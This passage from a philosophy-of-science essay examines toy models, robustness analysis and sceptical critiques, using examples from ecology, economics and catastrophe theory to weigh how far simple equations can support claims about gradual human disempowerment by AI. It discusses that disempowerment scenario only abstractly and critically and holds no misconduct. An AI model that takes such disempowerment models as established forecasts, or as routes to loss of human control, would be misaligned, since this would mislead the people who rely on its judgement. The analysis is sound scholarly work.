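Physicists also use drastically simple models with little worry, and Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) explain why in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*. A model of the Earth circling the Sun that leaves out every other planet is an "embedded" toy model, because it belongs to a well-confirmed theory, Newton's mechanics. Astronomers can use the theory to put the other planets back and calculate how much the orbit changes. They can therefore treat the simple model as approximately true, and it gives a how-actually explanation.

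Schelling's model is "autonomous", meaning that it has no such theory behind it. It leaves out income and assumes that everyone knows the colour of their neighbours and can move at will. No theory predicts what happens when one corrects these assumptions, or how mild preferences combine with poverty and discrimination. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives only how-possibly understanding, but they allow that some other autonomous models may give more.

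They name three uses for how-possibly understanding: it can settle whether an outcome is possible or necessary, help researchers build better models, and help students grasp an idea. Their example of the second use comes from physicists who study economies. In one model, two people meet, pool all their money and split it at random. If they have $30 and $70, and chance gives the first person a fifth of the pool, they leave with $20 and $80. After many meetings, the distribution of money resembles that of incomes in many real economies, although the people in the model have no plans, preferences or intelligence. Later researchers let people keep some savings out of each exchange, which improved the match with income data.

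However, greater realism can make a model harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues describe the sociologist Peter Hedström's model of youth unemployment in Stockholm, which simulates 87,924 people with characteristics taken from demographic records. It is far more realistic than Schelling's coins, but probably nobody can understand all its workings at once. By contrast, anyone can check the influence equation's arithmetic by hand, but there is no theory for adding elections, trade unions or a second country to it.

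### Can a credible model be impossible?

Treating credibility as evidence of possibility assumes that credible things are possible. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, doubts that they always are. In Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, because some people can see the future. The story is coherent and its characters behave sensibly, but it may well describe something impossible, since it depends on effects that come before their causes. An early science-fiction story about a machine that disturbs the ether, the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled, would have seemed credible to a reader who did not know that the ether does not exist.

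Philosophers who treat imagination as a guide to possibility have the same problem. People can apparently imagine silver with the wrong atomic number, so there has to be some constraint on imagination. Sjölin Wirling considers two ways to provide a similar check on models. A defender could say that credibility in models differs from credibility in fiction and does indicate what is possible. But the comparison with fiction made the idea of credibility clear, and it was also the reason for thinking that people can judge credibility. Alternatively, a defender could trust judgements of credibility only from people with the right background knowledge, but would then have to explain what that knowledge is and how people acquire it.

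The answer depends on the kind of possibility in question. Physics would be enough to judge whether segregation without strong prejudice breaks a law of nature, but nobody thought it did. Schelling's readers wanted to know what was possible for people living in cities, and the social sciences have few laws that would settle such questions. Sjölin Wirling concludes only that appealing to a model's credibility does not settle them either, not that models teach us nothing about possibility.

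The objection is a serious one for disempowerment models. Readers judge a story about human decline by their sense of how people and governments behave, which they acquired in a world where every government has needed people. The story describes a world where governments no longer do. Like the reader who had not heard about the ether, they may find a sequence of events convincing because they lack the knowledge that would expose the mistake. They may just as easily dismiss a real danger because it resembles nothing they know.

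Some critics go further and deny that a highly simplified model can teach anything about a real target without outside information. Suppose someone says that Detroit could not have become segregated without strong prejudice. A board of coins gives that person no reason to change their mind unless people in Detroit have preferences like those the model assigns to the coins and can move when they are unhappy. Those facts come from surveys and housing records.

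As critics say, the facts must come from outside the model, but the model can show a consequence of those facts that people would otherwise miss. Long before Schelling wrote, people knew that some residents mildly preferred neighbours like themselves, but few had worked out that this could segregate a whole city. Without facts about Detroit, though, his result applies only to the coins he moved around a board.

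### Models as stand-ins

Sjölin Wirling has also proposed one way to justify claims about possibility. It builds on the philosopher Sònia Roca-Royes's idea that we learn what is possible for one thing from what has actually happened to relevantly similar things. In an example from *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (Sjölin Wirling 2022), a buyer wonders whether a young horse called Joey could jump a 1.3-metre fence. Joey never has, but Milton and Clover, horses of the same breed and size, do it regularly. They are Joey's "epistemic counterparts", and their jumps give good reason to think that Joey could do it too.

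Which similarities matter depends on the question. Clover has had a foal, but that doesn't show that Joey could have one, because she is a mare and he is a stallion. Sometimes there is no counterpart. No horse has jumped 2.55 metres, so on Roca-Royes's account the buyer should leave open whether Joey could.

Scientists often face this situation, for instance when they ask how a new virus might spread through a population that has never been exposed to it. Sjölin Wirling suggests that they then build a model of the epidemic to serve as the missing counterpart. If the model resembles the real population in the respects that matter for infection, what happens in the model is a good guide to what could happen outside it. The modeller needs equations rather than imagination alone because equations must be fully specified before they give any result, everyone who solves them gets the same one,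 and they can handle interactions too complex to follow in one's head.

This is a better defence than the comparison with novels, because critics know to look for a relevant difference between the model and the world. But it loses much of the modesty that made claims about possibility attractive. Some philosophers had weakened their claims from "this will happen" to "this could happen" because their models resembled nothing real. Sjölin Wirling replies that claims about possibility also need constraints, and that similarity is one good source of them, though there may be others. The proposal leaves open how we find out which similarities matter, and whether claims about what could happen need fewer of them than claims about what does.

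Epidemiologists can build models on a good deal of knowledge about how earlier viruses spread and how often people meet. For disempowerment, the comparable evidence is only partial. The oil states that Kulveit and colleagues cite still rely on human soldiers and officials. Groups that won the vote after centuries without it show that people can recover from having very little formal power, but they did so in societies that depended on their work. The question of what happens when a society needs almost no human labour is therefore closer to the case of Joey and the 2.55-metre fence.

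### Consistent with the equations, possible somewhere, possible here

When people say that a model shows disempowerment to be possible, they may be making any of three claims.

The weakest possibility claim is that the outcome is consistent with the equations. A disempowerment model can establish this with correct mathematics alone. The influence equation, for instance, gives a path to zero influence and identifies which erosion rates allow lasting human influence, and no survey could overturn either result. *Elucidating and embedding* (2025) distinguishes these two functions of a how-possibly explanation, specifying a process that could lead to an outcome and placing the outcome within a range of constrained possibilities.

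Showing that an outcome is possible is enough to refute an argument that rules it out. Because it has hysteresis, the influence equation is a counterexample to the argument that slow change is safe because people can always go back to the old arrangements. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues is a counterexample to the argument that better advice can't make people worse off because they are free to ignore it. This second refutation is especially good because it keeps the opponent's premise. People in the model are free to ignore the advice and still end up worse off. The influence equation is less persuasive to someone who expects people to fight harder as they lose influence, because it assumes that their efforts weaken instead. It doesn't show that fighting harder would fail.

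A stronger claim is that the mechanism could operate in some society, though perhaps not in ours. The equations alone cannot establish this. It takes evidence that real people and institutions can behave in all the ways the equations require at the same time, not just that each behavior is physically possible or occurs somewhere. For knowledge collapse, some community's members would have to cut their learning as steeply as the theorem requires, with nobody continuing to learn for other reasons. For the influence equation, small amounts of influence would have to be nearly useless for winning back more. That is plausible for strikes, where a handful of workers can achieve little, but less so for courts, where a single plaintiff can sometimes change the law. Acemoglu and colleagues come closer to supporting the claim, because economists can at least compare the choices of the people in their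 model with those of real students and professionals.

The strongest of the three is that the mechanism could operate in our society. To establish this, we would need to know roughly how fast AI is eroding human influence, how far we are from a threshold, and whether elections, courts or competition between countries would interrupt the process. A model can identify these quantities, but their values have to come from observation.

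In a much weaker sense, something could happen to us if nothing we know rules it out. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* distinguishes removing an apparent impossibility from our beliefs from offering a potential explanation of how a thing comes about. With e unmeasured, a value of 1.3, which would end human influence, is possible in this weak sense, and so is 0.5, at which human influence would thrive. Our ignorance gives no reason to favor either value. A reader who was sure that people could never lose their influence gradually may have good reason to reconsider after seeing the equations. A reader who already thought it might happen gains a possible route and a list of things to measure, but no reason to think it more likely.

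## The view that agreement among different models is evidence

A result from one small model may depend on a simplification its author made to keep the algebra easy. One way to check is to build several models of the same thing, with different simplifications, and see whether they agree. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis, and some of them think agreement is a reason to believe a result even if every model is false in its details. If they are right, several toy models that all end in human decline should worry people more than one does.

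### Truth from independent lies

The classic statement of the method comes from ecology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a complete model of a few interacting species might need 100 linked equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. No computer of the time could have solved the equations, and the answer would have been too complicated for a reader to understand. Ecologists therefore simplify, but then they can't easily tell whether a result reflects the biology or the simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. He called a result that they all yield a "robust theorem", and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

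One of Levins's robust theorems is that species evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions if their environment changes unpredictably. Levins derived it from a model with two kinds of environment, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model that includes genes.

Levins also gave an example of a theorem that fails the test. The standard equation for growth in a limited habitat seems to imply that fast breeders have smaller populations on average. This happens because a high breeding rate r also makes the population crash faster whenever it exceeds K, the number the habitat can support. Nobody intended r to do that. The result can reverse if a predator removes a fixed proportion p of the population:

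dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

The population x now settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 100 and p is 0.1, the population is 50 animals when r is 0.2 and 80 when r is 0.5, so the faster breeders are more numerous.

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models. We trust that a table is there partly because we can both see and touch it, and scientists trust a measurement more when different instruments give it. Wimsatt thought that all these practices are ways to separate what is real from what only seems real because of how we are looking.

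### Why a poison can help the prey

The standard example of a robust result is the Volterra principle. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain a pattern in fishery statistics from the Adriatic. When fishing declined during the First World War, predators made up a larger share of the fish, and their share fell again when fishing recovered. Critics disputed the statistics as early as 1927, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

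dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey without predators, a is how readily a predator catches them, b is how many new predators each catch produces, and m is the predators' death rate. Setting both speeds to zero gives a balance point at P = r/a and V = m/(ab). The populations circle around this point forever, but their averages over each cycle equal the values there.

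The average number of predators depends on how fast the prey breed, and the average number of prey depends on how fast the predators die. Predators hold steady only if there are just enough prey for their births to replace their deaths, and prey hold steady only if there are just enough predators to eat the surplus. A poison or fishing net that kills both species lowers the prey's growth rate r and raises the predators' death rate m, so on average there are fewer predators and more prey.

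In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) checked whether this holds in less simple models. One of them limits the habitat by multiplying r by (1 − V/K). Another also lets predators get full, so the number of prey each one catches approaches a maximum. The table uses invented values (r = 0.5, m = 0.2, a = 0.01, b = 0.2, K = 500 and a maximum catch of 3) and a poison that lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.3.

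| Model | Prey before poison | Prey after | Predators before | Predators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 150 | 50 | 40 |
| Limited habitat | 100 | 150 | 40 | 28 |
| Limited habitat, predators can get full | 122 | 208 | 46 | 32 |

The poison has the same effect in every row, but the endless cycles disappear once the habitat is limited, and the populations spiral in to the balance point instead. An ecologist with only the original equations could not have known which of these two results to take seriously.

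Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, found a gap in the case where predators get full. For some parameter values, such as K = 1,000 in this example, the populations cycle again, and nobody had shown that their averages still match the balance point. Räz also replaced the specific formulas with general ones and proved that, under two conditions, the ratio of predators to prey at the balance point always falls. The conditions are that the prey's growth rate does not increase with their numbers and that each predator catches more when prey are more common.

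The proof also shows where to look for exceptions, such as small populations that breed faster as they grow, or prey that become harder to eat in large numbers because they interfere with predators or are toxic. Räz concludes that the principle can fail even when the balance point is an attractor. In this general model, however, a balance point can be an attractor only if the number of predators there would fall as the number of prey rose. A weak enough poison applied to populations at such a point therefore has Volterra's effect.

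### From a common result to a conditional claim

Weisberg generalises from this example to a four-step procedure. A theorist first looks for a result common to a varied group of models, and then for the shared structure that produces it. Next, the theorist translates that structure from mathematics into a claim about the world. Finally, the theorist finds out what would break the link between the structure and the result.

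This produces a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) claims that if more predators mean fewer prey, and more prey mean more predators, then a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Räz's exceptions show that this claim is too broad, because it ignores how the prey's own growth depends on their numbers.

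A conditional claim can't be used to predict anything until someone shows that the structure is present in a real place and that nothing interferes with it. Weisberg prefers to establish this by observation, but thinks the models can help when data are scarce. If a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the structure, Weisberg argues, the real system very likely has it too. This is the least convincing step in the account. Modellers choose what goes into their models and often start from someone else's published model, so a structure may appear in many models because the modellers all read the same paper.

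### Changing the numbers, the equations and the kind of model

Weisberg and Reisman distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the parameter values. The Volterra principle has it, because in the original equations a poison that leaves r above zero favours the prey whatever the values of a, b, r and m. A result has structural robustness if it survives a change in the form of the equations, such as adding the limit on the habitat, and representational robustness if it survives a move to a different kind of model. Weisberg and Reisman tested representational robustness with computer simulations in which individual animals live and die partly by chance, and the poison still favoured the prey.

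Structural checks can matter much more than checks on the numbers. The influence equation has a threshold for any positive value of its constant 0.16, provided that the erosion rate e is low enough. Someone who varied only the numbers might think the threshold secure. But suppose that the S-shaped term, which makes a little influence nearly useless, gives way to one that rises steeply from the start:

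dh/dt = h/(0.4 + h) − e·h

The new curve, like the old one, passes through one half at h = 0.4 and levels off at 1. At e = 1, however, any society with some human influence moves to h = 0.6, so zero is no longer an attractor. Raising e to 1.3 ended human influence in the original equation, but here h settles at about 0.37 and returns to 0.6 if e returns to 1. Influence declines as AI erodes it, but there is no tipping point or hysteresis.

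People who build social models can run similar checks. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen's review of the uses of robustness analysis mentions researchers who change the rule for how discontented residents move in Schelling's model of segregation. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the elasticity condition for a trap is robust to changes in parameters, but a structural change, adding a steady inflow of knowledge, prevents total collapse.

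### Whether false models can support one another

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published a critique of Levins's paper. They argued that when several models all imply a result, the result must be true if at least one of the models is true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Modellers are nearly always in that position, because they simplify on purpose. Orzack and Sober took Levins to be offering a way of confirming claims without looking at the world. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) reports their complaint that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

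An astronomer around 1600 could have wrongly concluded that the Sun circles the Earth because two different models agreed that it does. In Ptolemy's model, the Sun and all the planets circle the Earth. In Tycho Brahe's, the planets circle the Sun, which itself circles the Earth.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that models are not simply true or false, because each combines a core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, with a variable part V, included for convenience. If C and V₁ together imply the result R, and so do C and V₂, then C implies R whenever either V₁ or V₂ holds. If the variable parts cover every possibility, C implies R on its own. If they cover only a wide range, a biologist may still conclude that C usually leads to R. Levins denied that this method bypasses observation, since modellers use observation to choose the core and later to test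 the predictions.

The reply is a good defence of the conditional claim, but it doesn't help the astronomer, whose core assumption was that the Earth stands still. "If the Earth stands still, the Sun moves around it" is sound, but the Earth does move, so the conditional doesn't show that the Sun moves around the Earth. Much of the later dispute is easier to follow if one asks whether a writer is defending the result itself or only the link between the core and the result.

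Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni brought the defence to economics in a 2010 paper, *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. They note that economists often replace one unrealistic assumption with another and derive much the same result. Some assumptions describe the causes that interest the economist, while others only make the mathematics tractable. If a result survives changes to the tractability assumptions, it doesn't depend on them, and economists may reasonably be more confident that those causes produce it.

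Their argument also relied on the variations being independent. Deriving a result with one simplifying assumption was not supposed to change the estimated probability of deriving it with another. The philosopher Margherita Harris objected in 2021 that the variations can't be independent, because the models share a core, so one successful derivation makes the next more likely to succeed. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this criticism but argues that agreement among models can slightly increase confidence in a result without independence. High confidence is much harder to get, because it requires dealing with every false assumption in the models.

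Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova had made that last point in *Buyer Beware* (2011). They argued that robustness analysis replaces some of a model's idealisations but leaves others in every version. Many economic models, for example, assume that people pursue consistent goals and that markets reach an equilibrium, whatever else differs between them. Agreement among such models can't show that these assumptions are harmless. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that the method helps researchers discover hypotheses but does not confirm them.

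The objection applies even to the Volterra principle. Räz showed that Weisberg's three predator-prey models are all special cases of one general model, so they were never independent evidence for the principle. Räz thinks this is an improvement, because one proof with weak assumptions covers far more cases than three examples. But all of Räz's cases have two species, and none lets predators interfere with each other. Volterra himself found that the principle needs restating for more species. It isn't clear what the principle would mean for an animal that is both predator and prey.

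Trust in a family of models doesn't automatically extend to new subjects either. Weisberg's reply to Orzack and Sober depends on what he calls low-level confirmation, the experience that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of thing. Ecologists have that experience with populations, so they can read a link in the equations as a link between causes. Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust! Handle with Care*, illustrate their doubts about Weisberg's account with Lotka-Volterra (predator-prey) models applied to the spread of technologies. The success of those equations with fish gives little reason to trust them for technologies, and there is even less experience to support an equation for human influence.

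### What a modeller learns from a derivation

In 2025, Orzack and Sober, with Brian McLoone, raised another, more technical objection. In standard probability theory, a perfect reasoner already knows every consequence of every assumption. If a model implies a result, that implication is a mathematical truth, so it already had a probability of 1, and learning it should not change anyone's beliefs.

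Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real modellers don't know everything that follows from their equations until they have worked it out. Lehtinen proposes two rules for them. Deriving a result from a new combination of assumptions should make a modeller more confident that each of them matters to the result. Deriving it without some assumption should remove the suspicion that this assumption was responsible. Suppose prey can't hide in the first predator-prey model but can in the next, and the poison has the same effect in both. The modeller can then stop suspecting that the lack of hiding places produced the result.

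This seems right, but the rules alone confirm only the link between the core and the result. To draw conclusions about the world, a modeller also needs observations that bear on the same core, and even then Lehtinen expects the added support to be indirect and perhaps never very strong.

Climate science has such observations. Models that include the rise in carbon dioxide reproduce the warming of about 1°C that has already happened, while versions without it typically do not. Agreement among models helps to identify which parts account for this success. If checks show that the forecast of future warming depends on the same parts, the past record supports the forecast. Models of human disempowerment have no comparable record to be tested against.

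### When a new model rules out a rival

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new method of getting a result supports a hypothesis if it rules out a rival explanation that earlier methods had not. A different method is not enough by itself, because most differences between methods are irrelevant.

The main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Molecules might have been hitting them, as Einstein later proposed, or the pollen might have had a sexual drive that moved it. Inorganic grains have no such drive but also jiggle, which counts against the second explanation in a way that another thousand trials with pollen would not.

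For models, the rival explanation is usually that some simplification produces the result. A second model that agrees helps rule this out if it drops the suspect simplification and the result could have disappeared. If critics suspect that a collapse comes from an S-shaped curve, another model with an S-shaped curve doesn't address their objection, even if its subject is very different.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that the account carries over from experiments to models. Molecules in the water can explain why an experimenter sees the grains move, but a fact about the climate can't by itself explain why a computer program gives a certain number. The explanation also requires that the program track the climate in the relevant respect, and not just by luck.

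Harris considers two climate programs that both predict more than 2°C of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Clouds are smaller than the programs' grid cells, which are typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide, so programmers represent them with a formula, and the two programs use incompatible formulas. If the choice of formula matters to the result, at most one program can be right for good reasons, so their agreement can't show that both are. If it doesn't matter, the programs were bound to agree, and the second run added no evidence. Harris concludes that Schupbach's account doesn't apply even to a researcher who is unsure which case holds.

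That conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who already knows which side a hidden coin shows learns nothing by looking at it, but someone who doesn't know learns something. Likewise, a researcher who was unsure about the cloud formula has learned that the result survives a change in it. Harris is right, though, that this is knowledge about programs, and both programs may still share a mistake about the oceans.

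Harris also describes a situation in which agreement clearly counts as evidence. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. If the people there name the same suspect one after another, and the detective has no reason to suspect collusion, the case against that suspect grows stronger, because the witness is more and more likely to be among those who have spoken. This matches the one case that Orzack and Sober allowed, in which at least one model is known to be true, but we don't know that the existing models of AI and society include a true one.

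According to Lehtinen's *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker concluded in 2011 that agreement among climate models doesn't by itself justify a significant increase in confidence, although researchers often find it reassuring. Climate groups share ideas and code, and they have the same gaps in their knowledge of clouds. Modellers of AI and society probably read one another's papers just as closely, and they have no equivalent of the physics that climate modellers know well.

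### When less communication stopped helping

Checks of this kind have also narrowed a famous result about science. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, simulates scientists choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist starts with a random opinion about the new treatment and tests whichever treatment looks better. The scientists share their results with their contacts, and everyone updates their opinions according to the rules of probability.

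Zollman compared communities in which every scientist hears from all the others with communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist hears only from two neighbours. The well-connected communities settled on a treatment faster, but the rings more often settled on the better one. This is because an unlucky run of early results can lead everyone in a well-connected community to abandon the new treatment at the same time, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, those results spread slowly, so some scientists keep testing the new treatment.

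The finding attracted attention because it seemed to give real communities a reason to share less. Zollman later compared it with the history of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the idea was largely right.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor checked Zollman's result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They kept his basic model but varied the number of scientists, the number of trials each runs at a time, and how much the treatments differ. The ring had an advantage only in a small region where the problem is very hard, with few scientists, small samples or nearly identical treatments. Elsewhere the connected communities were about as reliable and faster.

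Suppose the old treatment cures 50 percent of patients. If the new one cures 50.1 percent, a batch of 1,000 trials will make it look worse about 46 percent of the time. Misleading evidence is then common, so it helps if some people don't hear it. If the new one cures 55 percent, a batch of that size will mislead less than one time in a thousand, so there is hardly any misleading evidence to protect people from.

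Zollman's mathematics was correct, but varying three numbers in his model, without questioning its form, was enough to show that advice to communicate less would be bad for most of the communities the model can describe. Rosenstock and colleagues argued that only robust results of such models should inform advice to real scientists. Zollman's result can still matter for research on small effects with small samples, but a community would need to know that it is doing such research before deciding to share less.

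## The view that models return what was put into them

Rosenstock and colleagues showed how much Zollman's result depended on three parameters in his model. Sceptics about toy models think such checks miss the larger problem, which is that modellers usually settle the outcome when they choose their equations. On this view, a model in which humanity declines mainly shows that its author expected this outcome.

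### Why algebra can't supply facts

Solving an equation is a deduction, and a valid deduction adds no information to its premises. When an astronomer forecasts a comet's position next month, the information comes from measurements of its position on several nights and a well-tested theory of gravity. Nobody measured anything to write the influence equation, so its threshold of 0.2 is not a fact about any country.

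Modellers also have great freedom in choosing equations. To get a society with attractors at 0 and 0.9 and a threshold at 0.3, one can simply write

dh/dt = −h(h − 0.3)(h − 0.9)

Influence then falls from h = 0.1 and rises from h = 0.5, as intended. A modeller who wants a society that recovers from any loss can use dh/dt = 0.9 − h instead, while dh/dt = −h makes influence decline toward zero from any starting level. It would be easy to make up a story about AI and institutions to fit each equation.

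Published models are less crude than this, but researchers revise them before anyone else sees them. Researchers who set out to understand disempowerment may, without being dishonest, keep changing terms until the model produces it and then stop. Readers who see only the last version can't tell how many earlier versions had good outcomes for people, so a model with a bad outcome is weak evidence that real societies will have one.

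### Rigour, chameleons and the feeling of an explanation

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made a more specific complaint in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics*, that the details economists add to a model may help to produce its result. Economic models try to isolate one cause, as Galileo did when he rolled balls down smooth slopes to find out what gravity does when little else interferes. But economists have few general principles from which to derive a result, so they add details to an imaginary economy until the result follows. One of Cartwright's examples is Christopher Pissarides's model of unemployment, in which workers lose skills while out of work, so a brief slump can have lasting effects. The model also assumes that workers live for exactly two periods. The derivation is rigorous, but it establishes only what lost skills would do in an economy built like that one.

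Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, worries about how people use such results. *Chameleons* (2014) describes models that people offer as guides to policy but defend as mere theory when someone questions an assumption. One example is a model in which heavy borrowing is best for banks. It assumes that customers will pay extra for safe, liquid claims such as deposits, and it leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest. Pfleiderer argues that one can find assumptions to support almost any conclusion. He proposes comparing a model's assumptions with what we already know about the world before taking its conclusions seriously.

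Models of AI can also be used to recommend policy and then defended as only theoretical when someone questions their assumptions. For example, the MIT Stone Center calls for a two-phase policy in general, but the theorem supports it only when effort is highly elastic. If a critic objected that doctors don't stop studying so readily, a defender of the model could easily give that answer.

Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott go further in *It's Just a Feeling* (2013), which responds to a puzzle from the philosopher Julian Reiss: economic models are false, only true accounts explain, and yet economic models seem to explain. Alexandrova and Northcott deny that the models explain. A neat model may make people feel that they understand something, but that feeling is not evidence that the causes named in the model are at work. They accept that models can suggest ideas, as game theory did when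 the US government designed its auctions of radio spectrum in the 1990s. But no single model fitted the actual auctions, and the designers relied heavily on laboratory experiments to find rules that worked. By this standard, a model of disempowerment could suggest what researchers should investigate, but any explanation would have to come from their findings.

### A dog, a war and a stock market

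In the 1970s mathematicians applied one family of tipping models to almost everything, and the dispute that followed is a good test of the sceptical view. The French mathematician René Thom had found that, under certain conditions, sudden changes in systems with up to four controlling factors take only seven basic shapes. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named the field catastrophe theory and used the shapes to model animals, markets and nations. The most popular shape, the cusp, corresponds to the equation

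dx/dt = a + bx − x³

Here x is the behaviour, a pushes it in one direction or the other, and b determines how it responds. If b is zero or negative, x changes smoothly with a. If b is 3, there are two attractors whenever a lies between −2 and 2. If a starts very low and rises to 2, x gradually rises to −1. The lower attractor then disappears and x jumps to 2. If a then decreases, x stays on the upper attractor until a reaches −2.

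Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* (1976) starts with a model of aggression in dogs. In this model, a is the dog's rage minus its fear, and b is their sum. An observer can judge rage by how far the mouth is open and fear by how far the ears lie back. A calm dog changes its behaviour gradually, but a dog that is both furious and frightened will either attack or flee. If an attacking dog slowly becomes more afraid, it keeps attacking until it suddenly runs away.

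Zeeman applied the same surface to nations, with threat and cost in place of rage and fear. In this model, a country might make one concession after another and then abruptly declare war. In his stock market model, a is excess demand, b is the share of stock that speculators hold, and a crash is a jump to the lower attractor. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser 2003) describes another model, of unrest at Gartree prison in 1972. Zeeman measured the prisoners' tension by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and their alienation by adding punishments and segregation.

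### What the critics objected to

Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, took the war model as their main example. Isnard and Zeeman had offered their models as modest examples that might interest social scientists in the method. Sussmann and Zahler replied that such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". The dog model illustrates their criticism. Zeeman infers the shape of the surface from the observation that a furious, frightened dog does one of two opposite things. He assumes two kinds of behaviour with nothing stable between them, then derives a sudden switch from one to the other.

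Sussmann and Zahler also found the hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched, and thought users of the models could learn nothing from Thom's theorem. The theorem covers systems that always move downhill on a fixed landscape, as a stretched rubber band relaxes toward its lowest energy. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory, agrees that this condition is a serious problem for many economic applications. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope*, a step-by-step guide for economists, also concludes that the theory has limited relevance to economic modelling.

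The cusp surface doesn't even determine whether a change is hard to reverse, which matters most for disempowerment. It shows that two states are possible under the same conditions, but the modeller needs a further assumption about when the system moves from one to the other. Zeeman notes that water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure, so its density jumps without hysteresis.

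Rosser accepts most of the criticism of the prison model, which used arbitrary measures and poor statistics. In 1983, Thom largely agreed with the critics about catastrophe theory's practical use, but defended it as a way to understand and classify similar situations.

### How the defenders answered

Some of the defence concerned the critics' conduct. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, pointed to letters listing errors and misquotations in a review that the two critics had published in *Nature*. These complaints may well be fair, but they don't improve the prison model.

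Zeeman had conceded part of the objection in advance, writing of the behavioural models that "it cannot yet be said to explain the behavior". The models are phenomenological, meaning they describe a pattern without deriving it from its causes. The textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology* defends such models as more precise than most verbal theories in psychology. In its model of attitudes to abortion, *a* is the information a person has and *b* is how much they care. The model predicts that people who care little will change their minds gradually, while people who care a great deal will resist new information for a long time and then switch abruptly.

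Researchers can test whether a person's opinion is jumping between attractors or just changing fast by stopping the flow of new information halfway through the change. An opinion that was just changing fast should stay at the halfway point, but one jumping between attractors should keep moving. This test matters because Sussmann, in *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976), professed a "Popperian" view of science, which requires theories to risk being refuted by observation.

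Zeeman's model of fish that defend a nest on a coral reef makes an even better prediction. An owner chased home by a larger fish turns to fight only once it is close to the nest, and an owner chasing a larger fish away gives up at some distance from the nest. The cusp implies that the owner turns to fight closer to the nest than where it gives up the chase. Few people would have seen this in the starting assumptions, and a diver could test it.

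Rosser's best case is the stock market. In 1977 the two critics called Zeeman's model unscientific because its trend-following speculators lacked rational expectations, meaning that they did not make the best use of the available information. That criticism now looks weak, because the American stock market fell 22 percent in a day ten years later and economists now often include trend-followers in their models of markets. But Zeeman's economic hypothesis, that a market becomes unstable as trend-followers come to outweigh traders who know what the stock is worth, can be stated without a cusp. Rosser acknowledges that few of the later models use catastrophe theory explicitly, so what survived was mostly the hypothesis that Zeeman had put into his model.

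### Deriving a tipping point instead of assuming one

*Complex systems research in Psychology* contrasts these models with mechanistic ones, in which a tipping shape follows from assumptions about the parts. Its example is the spruce budworm, an insect that strips the needles from vast areas of forest every 30 to 40 years. In 1978 the ecologists Ludwig, Jones and Holling modelled these outbreaks with an equation that, after a change of units, reads

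du/dt = ru(1 − u/q) − u²/(1 + u²)

Here u is the number of budworms, r is how fast they multiply, and q is the number the forest can support. The last term is what birds eat. According to the Santa Fe Institute's chapter, this term is S-shaped because birds switch to budworms only once budworms become common, and a fixed number of birds can eat only so many.

With r = 0.5 and q = 10, the population has attractors at about 0.7 and 7.3 and a threshold at 2, so a quiet forest can tip into an outbreak. With q = 5, the only attractor is at about 0.6, so there is no outbreak state. Whether the equation produces a tipping point therefore depends partly on the forest's size. Ecologists can also measure how birds feed without seeing an outbreak, so their evidence for the S-shaped term does not depend on the outbreaks they want to explain.

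The influence equation uses the same S-shaped formula, but no such evidence supports it, because nobody has measured how much influence people gain from the influence they already have.

### Do AI scenarios leave out the brakes?

Jedlička makes a similar complaint about verbal scenarios of gradual disempowerment. If authors include only feedback that makes matters worse, their scenarios will end in decline. Jedlička blames technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The counterexamples include English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters whose union bargained over AI in 2023. Jedlička admits that the textile workers' direct impact was often short-lived.

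A small calculation can test whether mutual reinforcement is enough to cause a collapse. Let u be the loss of human influence in the economy and v the loss in the state, both measured from today's level:

du/dt = −u + cv + s

dv/dt = −v + cu + s

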